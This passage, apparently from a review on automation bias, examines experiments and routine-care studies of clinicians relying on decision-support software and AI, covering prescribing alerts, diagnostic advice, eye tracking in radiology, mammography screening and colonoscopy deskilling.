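An expert who first says 20%, sees 35% from the AI and settles on 27.5% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. The average weight in the experiment was about 0.5, so experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. If the true figure is 20%, this expert has crossed the threshold for what the study counts as automation bias. But averaging is a sensible way to combine two independent estimates of similar quality, and the expert may have examined the tissue as carefully as before, so the mistake need not involve over-trust or less checking. The experts also had some ability to recognise bad advice. When the AI's estimate was worse than their own, they still moved towards it, but by less.

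The harmful switches were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, but both groups were small and very variable. Experts gave the AI slightly more weight when they had only ten seconds (0.54 against 0.48), a statistically significant difference. A dentist who is running late may do the same. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as in Dratsch's study.

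The 7% figure has two weaknesses. People are inconsistent at this task, and the experts never made a second set of estimates without the AI, so nobody knows how many of the 38 changes would have happened anyway. Rosbach and colleagues also find it reassuring that 7% falls within Goddard's range of 6% to 11%. But a negative consultation can happen only when the software is wrong and the clinician was right to begin with, and many of the 560 occasions did not meet both conditions. The rate therefore depends heavily on how often the software is wrong, and two studies can have the same 7% rate even if the clinicians in one are far more likely to follow wrong advice.

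### Wrong diagnoses

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) compared right and wrong advice with no advice, as Lyell's group had done. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays from real patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for a diagnosis. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. By the same calculation as for the prescribing alerts, a mixture of the two would lower accuracy overall if more than about a fifth of the predictions came from the biased model.

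Some of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images showing the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With the biased model, accuracy was 9.1 points below the unaided level with explanations and 11.3 points below without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports a similar result from a study that did not plant errors. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation, but the difference the explanation made was not significant.

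A picture highlighting the areas a model relied on is not independent evidence about the patient. It can expose an error if the highlighted area is plainly wrong, but the model's conclusion can still be wrong when the area is right. An explanation may also make the output more persuasive. Rosbach's group displayed several alongside the AI's estimates and suspect that these may have encouraged people to rely on it.

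*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) is the newest of these diagnostic trials, and its advice came from a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. One group received the original recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

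Blinded assessors scored the physicians' reasoning, including the diagnoses they considered, the evidence they gave and the next steps they proposed. The group with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with flawed recommendations also gave an accurate top diagnosis less often, by 18 percentage points after adjustment.

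The effect of a single flawed recommendation was probably larger than this. Only half of the recommendations were flawed, so if the sound ones helped both groups equally, the whole gap comes from the three patients with flawed recommendations, and for them it would be about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so some physicians in the flawed group may never have seen the errors.

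The training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. The study can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, tested a possible remedy, discussed in a later section.

### Would wrong advice from anyone do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. On this view, physicians who accept a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT might have accepted it just as readily from a colleague or a textbook, so the experiment is not evidence that they trust machines more.

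The best test of this compares the same wrong advice under different labels. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice on X-rays. People wrote all of the advice, as Roy and colleagues point out, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether the label named an AI or a human expert, which supports the objection.

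The specialists in that experiment also rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. If their doubts had made them check more carefully, wrong advice labelled as AI should have done less damage, but it did not. This suggests that telling clinicians to be more sceptical may not be enough, although the difference in ratings may have been too small to change how the specialists worked.

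The label sometimes matters. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a follow-up that used the same materials but tested physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays. They were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. But the advice was correct, so the study doesn't show whether non-specialists would also be more likely to follow wrong advice if they believed it came from an AI.

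Some of Goddard's evidence also fits the objection. The highest rate of negative consultations in her review, 11%, came from a study in which physicians switched from right answers to wrong ones after ordinary reading in electronic information sources they had chosen themselves.

Qazi's trial can't settle the question because it had no group that received the same errors from a human source and no group that worked without AI. Without an unaided group, we also can't tell how much of the 14-point difference came from correct recommendations raising scores and how much from flawed ones lowering them. If physicians would have scored 73% unaided, the correct recommendations would account for nearly all of the difference, and the flawed ones would have done no harm on average. If they would have scored 85%, the flawed recommendations would account for nearly all of it. The unaided score could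 also be anywhere between those figures or outside them.

The objection is weaker for omissions. A wrong diagnosis is false information, and people may believe it for the same reasons they believe a textbook. When an alert fails to appear, nobody has told the prescriber anything false. The prescriber is misled only if they expect the software to flag dangers and so take its silence as an all-clear. The same could happen with a colleague who had offered to check the prescriptions, but not with a textbook. General gullibility doesn't easily explain why Lyell's students were 29 points more likely to miss a dangerous medicine when the alert was missing than when they knew there would be no alerts.

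It makes no difference to the patient whether a colleague would have been equally misleading, but it matters for prevention. If people accept wrong advice from any source, warnings about AI in particular are misdirected, and clinicians need ways to test any claim, including a colleague's. Software can also spread an error more widely than a colleague can, because it can repeat the error for every similar patient in every practice that uses it.

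### Error rates far above those of real systems

Half of the alert sets in Lyell's experiment were wrong, as were half of the recommendations given to Qazi's flawed-advice group and nearly a third of the last 40 suggestions in Dratsch's experiment. Researchers choose such high error rates because rarer errors would give them too few cases to learn from. If one set of alerts in a hundred had been wrong, Lyell's 120 students would have encountered about seven wrong sets between them.

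These rates could make the effect look larger or smaller than it would be in a clinic. Participants who kept seeing errors may have become suspicious, and so more alert than a clinician whose software is nearly always right. AHRQ warns that clinicians may catch fewer of an AI's errors when errors are rare, and the simulator and baggage-screening studies also suggest this.

On the other hand, participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer, and some may put in less effort than they would at work. The researchers also told Lyell's students that the alerts were "highly accurate", which wasn't true of the alerts the students then saw. Software suppliers presumably don't describe a system that is wrong half the time this way, so the experimenters created some of the students' trust themselves.

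The kind of error probably matters as much as its frequency. Lyell's group withheld alerts for medicines that were plainly unsafe. Real software may fail more often on cases that are hard for everyone, such as decay beside an old filling. Clinicians would then miss more of these cases than of obvious ones, with or without software, so the extra harm from using the software could be larger or smaller than in the experiment.

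An experimental error rate should therefore never be used as a clinical one. With all these reservations, an experiment can estimate the damage done when the software is wrong, which one can then combine with the software's actual error rate. If alerts were wrong for 2% of patients with a dangerous prescription, then at the students' error rates prescribers would miss 9.7% of the dangerous medicines (0.98 × 8.3 + 0.02 × 77.8), compared with 49.1% without alerts. Even if the rarity of errors made prescribers so inattentive that they missed every danger the software failed to flag, the total would rise only to 10.1%. Rare errors can do only limited damage overall when the software is otherwise this helpful, though they can still harm individual patients.

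### Which links of the chain these experiments reach

These experiments mainly test the third link, that clinicians miss the software's errors. The best evidence comes from Lyell's and Jabbour's experiments, which compared wrong output with no output, and Goddard's pooled result is consistent with theirs. Wrong output leads some clinicians to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. Dratsch's and Qazi's studies are compatible with this but can't show it on their own, because their participants never worked unaided.

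The claim that over-trust makes clinicians check less is largely untested. The labels in Gaube's study came closest to varying what people believed, and the change in belief did not alter the damage from wrong advice.

These experiments cannot measure harm to patients because the decisions had no consequences for anyone. The severity ratings in Lyell's study show only what could have happened if a student had prescribed those medicines on a ward and no pharmacist or nurse had stopped them.

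The evidence is weakest for the claim that clinicians check less, because all of these results measure participants' decisions and not how much they checked. A student who never opened the drug reference and one who read the entry but still withheld the safe medicine are each counted as making one commission error.

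## Direct measurements of checking: look-ups, viewing time and eye movements

The simulated prescribing system also logged which pages of the drug reference each student opened and for how long. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the log to compare checking with and without alerts. They dropped the scenarios with interruptions because the interruptions came while students were checking, which left 240 scenarios in each condition. The page for each patient's dangerous medicine gave students enough information to recognise the danger.

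| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the dangerous medicine's page | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Missed the danger after opening the page | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Missed the danger without opening the page | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

When the software was on but gave no alert for the dangerous medicine, students opened that medicine's page a third as often as when they knew there was no software. The three-condition design rules out careless students and hard patient cases as explanations for the difference.

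The students still did some checking. When a false alert appeared for a safe medicine, they opened that medicine's page 48.9% of the time. The alerts seem to have steered what they checked, because they looked up flagged medicines about half the time, whether the flag was right or wrong, but rarely looked up a dangerous medicine that the software had missed. A dentist who worked this way would hide the outline on the sound molar and study the surface underneath, but would not go back to the unmarked premolar. A warning might not change this, because the researchers had already told these students that the alerts could be wrong and shown them how to check with the drug reference.

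Part of the gap between 47% and 15% may come from the instructions. In the scenarios without alerts, the researchers told students that the software was off and advised them to use the drug reference. They did not give this advice when the software was on.

### Time spent reading the reference

Students spent 34% of their task time reading the reference when they had no alerts, 18.2% with correct alerts and 26.6% with wrong ones. These figures leave out the 35% of scenarios in which students opened no pages. A software fault also lost the timings for about a fifth of the remaining scenarios. Eleven of the 120 students never opened a page, and 34 opened at least one in every scenario.

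The share of task time spent reading is an imperfect measure of checking. When an alert appeared, the student had to remove the order or give a reason for overriding it. This made the task longer, so the share spent reading would have fallen a little even if the student read just as much.

Students seem to have been willing to spend only about a minute on the reference, however many medicines they had to look up. They spent 33.6% of their time on it when they had three medicines to prescribe and 19.5% when they had eight, but the median scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds with the short list and 5 minutes 25 seconds with the long one. That makes roughly a minute of reading in both cases, or about 18 seconds per medicine for the short list and 8 for the long one. These are rough estimates, because the medians include scenarios in which students opened no page.

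When the alerts were correct, they gave students the same information as the dangerous medicine's page, and reading less did no visible harm. Students who opened the page missed the danger 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How much of the damage came from not looking

The table allows a rough estimate of how much the missing look-ups mattered. In these scenarios, wrong alerts raised the share of missed dangers from 47.1% to 77.1%, an increase of 30 points. Suppose that students had opened the page as rarely as they did with wrong alerts, but had otherwise missed dangers at the rates seen without alerts:

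0.154 × 35.4 + 0.846 × 57.5 = 54.1%

The drop in look-ups would then account for 7 of the 30 points. Using the error rates from the wrong-alert condition instead gives about 12 points. On these figures, fewer look-ups explain roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the extra misses.

This estimate could be well off, because students chose for themselves whether to open the page. The look-ups may have mattered more than it suggests, if the software deterred the students who most needed to read the page, or less, if the students who opened it already suspected something. Lyell and colleagues think reduced checking very likely caused errors, which is plausible, but they randomised the alerts and not the look-ups.

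Much of the remaining increase came from students who did not open the page. Without software, 42.5% of them avoided the dangerous medicine, presumably because they knew enough to recognise it, but only 17.2% did when the software was on and gave no alert. Some of these students may have had a doubt and dismissed it because no alert appeared, which would be the misuse or raised threshold that Alberdi and colleagues describe. A log of look-ups can't detect this, because the student already had the relevant knowledge and gave it too little weight.

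### Looking but not seeing

On 37 occasions, a student opened the page for a dangerous medicine that the software had failed to flag. The student prescribed the medicine anyway on 17 of those occasions (46%).

This may be the "looking but not seeing" mentioned earlier, in which people miss what is in plain view, such as a typo or a cyclist at a junction. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, describe such errors in driving, reading medical images and laboratory search tasks. They argue that these errors come from mental processes that usually serve people well.

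Lyell and colleagues favour an explanation from earlier automation research, that people who rely on a machine put less mental effort into the information they open. They support it with a companion analysis of the same experiment, which found that students who made omission errors experienced a lower mental load than those who did not. But the low load may be a result of missing the danger, since students who did not notice it did not have to think about how to deal with it. If the explanation were right, we would also expect a difference in load for commission errors, but the analysis found none.

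People without software can also look without seeing. Without any alerts, 35% of the students who opened the right page still missed the danger. The figure was 46% in the wrong-alert condition, but with only 37 openings there, the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of these students may not have looked, since the log records that a page was open but not what the student read. Others may have read the warning and decided that it didn't apply to this patient.

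*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) summarises a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. Clinicians therefore can't use a feeling of ease or certainty to judge whether they have checked enough.

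### Verification complexity

Verification complexity is how much work it takes to confirm that an output is right. A dentist can check an outline on a bitewing by hiding it and looking at one surface. Checking a software recommendation for how soon a patient should return would take much longer, because it is based on years of records. In the earlier rule for when to check, higher complexity increases the effort of a check and usually lowers the chance that it will reveal an error.

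Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed experiments from healthcare and other fields and found automation bias even in people who had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis and were complex to verify. This seems to contradict the simulator studies, in which people with a single task caught the machine's failures very efficiently. The difficulty of checking could explain the difference. People can check a gauge at a glance, so they neglect it only when something else occupies them, whereas a diagnosis can take so much work to check that they skip it even when they have nothing else to do. The evidence for this is limited, because the studies reported automation bias in very different ways and few tested it against a control condition.

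Verification complexity might also explain why students checked flagged medicines so much more often than unflagged ones. Confirming an alert takes one look-up, while confirming that no alert was missed takes one for every other medicine on the list. But if the extra work were the main obstacle, students should have opened the dangerous medicine's page much less often when the list was longer. When the alerts were wrong, they opened it 17.5% of the time with three medicines and 13.3% with eight, a difference that could be due to chance.

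### Where people look when software marks an image

Eye trackers record fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot, and so show which parts of an image a person examined. *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) tracked the eyes of 47 untrained people as they searched for targets hidden in visual noise. For some of them, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors.

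In both experiments, people with CAD examined less of the image than people without it, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, a news report on the study. In the first, they also missed more of the unmarked targets. In the second, where Diagnostic Imaging reports that the targets were easier to find, they did not miss significantly more. Searching less of the image therefore doesn't always lead to more misses, perhaps because people can notice an obvious target out of the corner of the eye, while a faint one probably has to be looked at directly.

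Drew and colleagues concluded that CAD "can engender a sense of certainty that can lead to incomplete search". That is over-trust, or close to it, but eye movements don't measure how certain a person felt. A simpler possibility is that a mark draws people's eyes and uses up time they would have spent looking elsewhere, whatever they think of the software. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, point out that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked and can seldom check everything, so they have to judge when to stop.

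### Radiologists with current AI

The Drew experiments used untrained people and an imitation of older software. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 breast screening radiologists with a commercial AI product. Each read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without the AI's scores for suspicious areas.

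With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast, compared with 11.1% without it, about a seventh less. Coverage includes only the area close to a fixation, so they may still have seen other parts of the breast. They looked at the cancers for longer with AI, 5.4 seconds compared with 4.4. Total reading time hardly changed, at 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without it, so measuring time alone would not have shown a drop in checking.

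They also read more accurately. Their average score on a common measure of how well readers tell cancers from healthy breasts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, but this increase was not quite statistically significant.

An overall gain of this kind can hide losses on cancers that the AI doesn't mark. If the AI had failed to mark 5 of the 75 cancers, and the missing marks had cut the radiologists' detection of those five from 60% to 40%, sensitivity across all 75 would have fallen by only 1.3 points. A gain on the other 70 could easily conceal that fall. Researchers have to count the unmarked cancers separately to find out whether narrower searching is dangerous.

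Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found almost the opposite change in searching. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a lung nodule or mass, first with boxes around suspicious places and again, at least two weeks later, without boxes. The researchers drew the boxes to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and specificity, and told the radiologists these figures.

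When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image than they did without boxes. Their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this pattern as finding fast and verifying thoroughly. But the session with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may have been slower and more thorough because the images or the task were new to them.

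The three radiologists differed sharply on 12 images that showed a nodule but had no box, even in the session with boxes. Two found slightly more of these nodules in the session with boxes than in the one without (8 compared with 7, and 7 compared with 5). The third found only 2 with boxes, compared with 8 without. The study's totals imply that this radiologist also missed all 12 unmarked nodules on images with a false box elsewhere, after finding 8 of them in the session without boxes. The main eye-movement results cover only correctly marked nodules, so they can't show whether this radiologist failed to look at the unmarked ones or looked and dismissed them.

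Both studies used far more diseased images than a screening clinic would see. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) used eye tracking to examine the harm from CAD when targets are rare, and its title suggests that the harm is greater in those conditions. A later section covers eye-tracking research on dentists.

### Colonoscopy

Software for colonoscopy marks possible polyps on the live video while the doctor withdraws the camera through the bowel. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review of 19 studies, reports that doctors who look more at the edges of the screen and of the bowel tend to find more lesions. One of the studies used eye-tracking glasses to record where 18 endoscopists looked during two minutes of withdrawal, and compared this with how often they usually found polyps.

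The software's marks could weaken this habit if they pull the doctor's gaze towards the middle of the screen. Testing this hypothesis would require recordings of the same doctors with and without the software. Withdrawal time would be a poor substitute for these recordings. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, an analysis of data from a randomised trial, notes that endoscopists differ greatly in how many precancerous growths they find even when they withdraw slowly enough.

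### Over-trust or a sensible saving of effort

A smaller search area or a skipped look-up doesn't show that someone trusted the software too much. In the Gommers study, the AI alone did better than the radiologists working with it. Jeremy Wolfe, one of Drew's co-authors, pointed this out in an editorial and wrote that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI", as AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports. On this view, the radiologists trusted the AI too little even though they looked at less of the breast. But the AI's better average performance doesn't settle how radiologists should treat an area it leaves unmarked, because a human reader adds most where the AI is wrong.

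The third radiologist's results in the chest X-ray study are harder to interpret. The researchers counted this reader as following the boxes on about 95% of the images. Sensitivity barely changed, from 79.2% without boxes to 80.8% with them, while specificity rose from 63.3% to 81.7%. With the boxes, the reader's results were almost the same as the boxes' own, and better overall than without them.

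The software drew no box on 60 of the images, 12 of which had a nodule. Working unaided, this radiologist found 8 of those nodules and raised a false alarm on 17 of the 48 healthy images. With the boxes switched on, the radiologist found 2 of the nodules and raised one false alarm. Relying on the absence of a box therefore meant 6 more missed nodules and 16 fewer false alarms. This was a bad trade if a missed nodule is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, which seems likely when the nodule could be lung cancer. The radiologist knew the software's true error rates, so it is hard to call this over-trust. It may still have been complacency, since the risk of missing a cancer justified a closer look.

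The researchers had warned the prescribing students that the alerts could be wrong, and half of the alert sets were wrong. Students who expected far fewer errors over-trusted the software. But given that expectation, it was fairly reasonable for them not to look up every medicine that had no alert, and criticising their diligence would not correct the expectation.

### The missing test of trust

In the experiments on prescribing, mammograms and chest X-rays, the researchers varied whether clinicians had software and, in the prescribing study, whether it was right. They did not randomly vary what clinicians believed about its reliability. The prescribing study shows that people look things up less when the software doesn't flag a problem, but it can't show that trust is why. Students may have trusted the software too much, sensibly saved effort or just followed the alerts.

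Measuring trust and checking in the same people would help a little. Outside medicine, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), cited by Lyell and colleagues, considered people's stated trust together with their monitoring. But a correlation between the two would not show which came first. Trust in a system may lead people to check it less, but they will then catch fewer of its errors, which may also lead them to trust it more.

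*Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* reports a hiring experiment that came closer to the necessary test. The researchers warned one group that an AI system for selecting job applicants could make errors, and logged how closely people examined the information behind its output. Compared with a control group, the warned group clicked more on the logged pages (about 58 times on average, compared with 42) and spent longer on the more detailed ones, but spent less time on the logged pages overall (about 231 seconds, compared with 310). Whether the warning increased checking therefore depends on the measure, and people within each group varied so much that neither the difference in clicks nor the difference in total time is firm. It is also unclear whether the warning changed what people believed.

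A proper test in dentistry would give every dentist the same software with the same errors, but tell one randomly chosen group that it finds 95% of decay and another that it finds 75%. Each dentist would then estimate how many of the next 100 surfaces the software has left unmarked have decay, and researchers would compare that estimate with the true figure. They would also use eye tracking to measure how long each dentist looked at the unmarked surfaces, and count how much of the decay there each one missed. If the two groups gave different estimates but spent the same time looking at those surfaces, over-trust would be an unlikely cause of reduced checking. A more likely cause would be that the software's marks draw dentists' eyes away from the unmarked surfaces.

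## Studies of assisted clinicians in routine care

Clinics that already use decision support keep records of real patients' care. In these clinics, the software makes errors at its real rate, and clinicians have often used it for months or years rather than an hour or two. Some studies also follow patients long enough to show whether a missed problem harmed them.

However, researchers usually have less control in these studies. Managers decide which clinics get the software and when, so the clinics that adopt it may differ from the rest, or may change in other ways at the same time. Researchers also don't plant errors, so they learn that an output was wrong only from a biopsy, a second opinion or a later illness, and some errors never come to light. Routine records seldom show how carefully clinicians checked.

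### Mammography software before current AI

The FDA first approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and by 2008 American radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. At the seven that introduced CAD during that time, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so about 30 more healthy women in every thousand had to come back for further tests. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been due to chance.

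The clear harm here was an increase in false alarms. This would be expected if radiologists acted on some of the software's wrong marks, and it is not evidence that they searched less.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covers a later period, 2003 to 2009. It compares about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD to 130,000 that they read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, so CAD made practically no difference on average.

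However, 107 of the 271 radiologists had worked both with and without CAD, so Lehman's group could compare each radiologist's performance under the two conditions. Their odds of detecting a cancer that was present were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). A radiologist who finds 87% of cancers unaided would therefore find about 78% with CAD. Across the confidence interval, the figure with CAD ranges from about 67% to almost 87%.

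This comparison rules out the explanation that weaker radiologists were more likely to use CAD. It doesn't rule out differences between the mammograms, because assignment to CAD wasn't random. It also can't show why sensitivity fell. Radiologists were supposed to read each mammogram unaided before looking at the marks. If some went straight to the marks, they would have missed more of the unmarked cancers, but the records don't show whether any did.

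### The MASAI trial of AI-supported screening

These results are weak evidence about current software, which has done much better. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The assignments took place from April 2021 to December 2022 (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The AI was Transpara 1.7.0, a commercial product (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

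The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which concern interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The sensitivity and specificity in the table come from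 a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, and the numbers of cancers are calculated from the published rates.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29%, without a loss of specificity. The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure, and it did.

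The sensitivity figures probably overstate the AI's benefit a little. The two groups were randomly chosen and almost the same size, so each should have had about the same number of women with cancer. Yet 420 cancers were diagnosed in the AI group and only 355 in the other. Most of the extra cancers that the AI helped to find would therefore not have become apparent within two years. Some would have appeared later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused trouble. Early decay that dental software finds might likewise have stayed as it was.

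### How less checking can go with better results

MASAI's designers deliberately cut the second reading of mammograms where the software rated the risk of cancer as lower, and then counted the cancers that screening missed. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists did 44% fewer readings, because most mammograms had one reader instead of two. Since this reduction in checking was planned, it is not complacency in the sense defined earlier.

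The radiologists may also have searched less carefully of their own accord, and the trial's totals can't show whether they did. In an invented example, 400 women in each group have a cancer that a radiologist could see on the mammogram. Two radiologists without AI find 260 of these cancers. The AI marks 340 of the 400, and radiologists using it find 320 of those 340. They find 15 of the 60 it leaves unmarked, whereas two radiologists without AI would have found 25.

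| | Marked by the AI | Left unmarked | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists without AI | 235 of 340 | 25 of 60 | 260 |
| AI-supported screening | 320 of 340 | 15 of 60 | 335 |

Radiologists using AI found 335 cancers, 75 more than those working without it, even though they missed ten because they checked less. Withdrawing the software would be a mistake, because 85 other women would then go undiagnosed. But the ten missed cancers also matter, and a clinic that could get its radiologists to search unmarked areas as well as they did before would find 345.

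To look for such a loss, researchers would have to collect the interval cancers that the AI had left unmarked and ask a panel how many were visible on the original mammogram. They would also need the same count for women whose mammograms two radiologists had read without AI. Similarly, if dentists find more decay after their practice buys software, that result favors the software but doesn't show how carefully they check the teeth it leaves unmarked.

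### Unassisted colonoscopies after AI arrived

A different worry is that clinicians who get used to AI become worse at working without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The study that did most to start the debate comes from four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021, then had it on for some days and off for others.

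In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures with the new system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

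The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

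AI may not have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. Patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas.

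Results from the days with AI strengthen this objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, also below the earlier 28.4%. Across all 1,382 procedures after the introduction, detection was 24.0%. Yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that such software raises detection by about 8 points. Either the doctors had become worse by more than the AI could make up for, or something else lowered detection on all days. Polish clinics that went through the same suspension without buying AI would have made a useful comparison.

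The drop was also uneven. Detection fell by 15 points among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the fourteen male doctors, it fell by 2.9 points, which could be chance. Detection fell most in the clinics where it had been highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, although there were too few to rule out a moderate drop.

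### Later studies of the same question

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The table shows these results beside the Polish ones, which are for adenomas of any size.

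| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Once it was gone, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. (The 36.3% looks like a lasting gain, but the patients in that phase were older, and the gain disappears after adjustment.)

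For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for after compared with before was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69), which is fairly good evidence against a large and lasting loss. Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors may have mainly overlooked small adenomas, which would not show up in the Norwegian study because it counted only polyps of 5 mm or more. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

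Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian doctors had stopped, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes this less convincing. It covered three years at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Like the Polish doctors, the doctors there worked both with and without AI during the same period, but their unassisted detection did not decline. However, three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a small loss.

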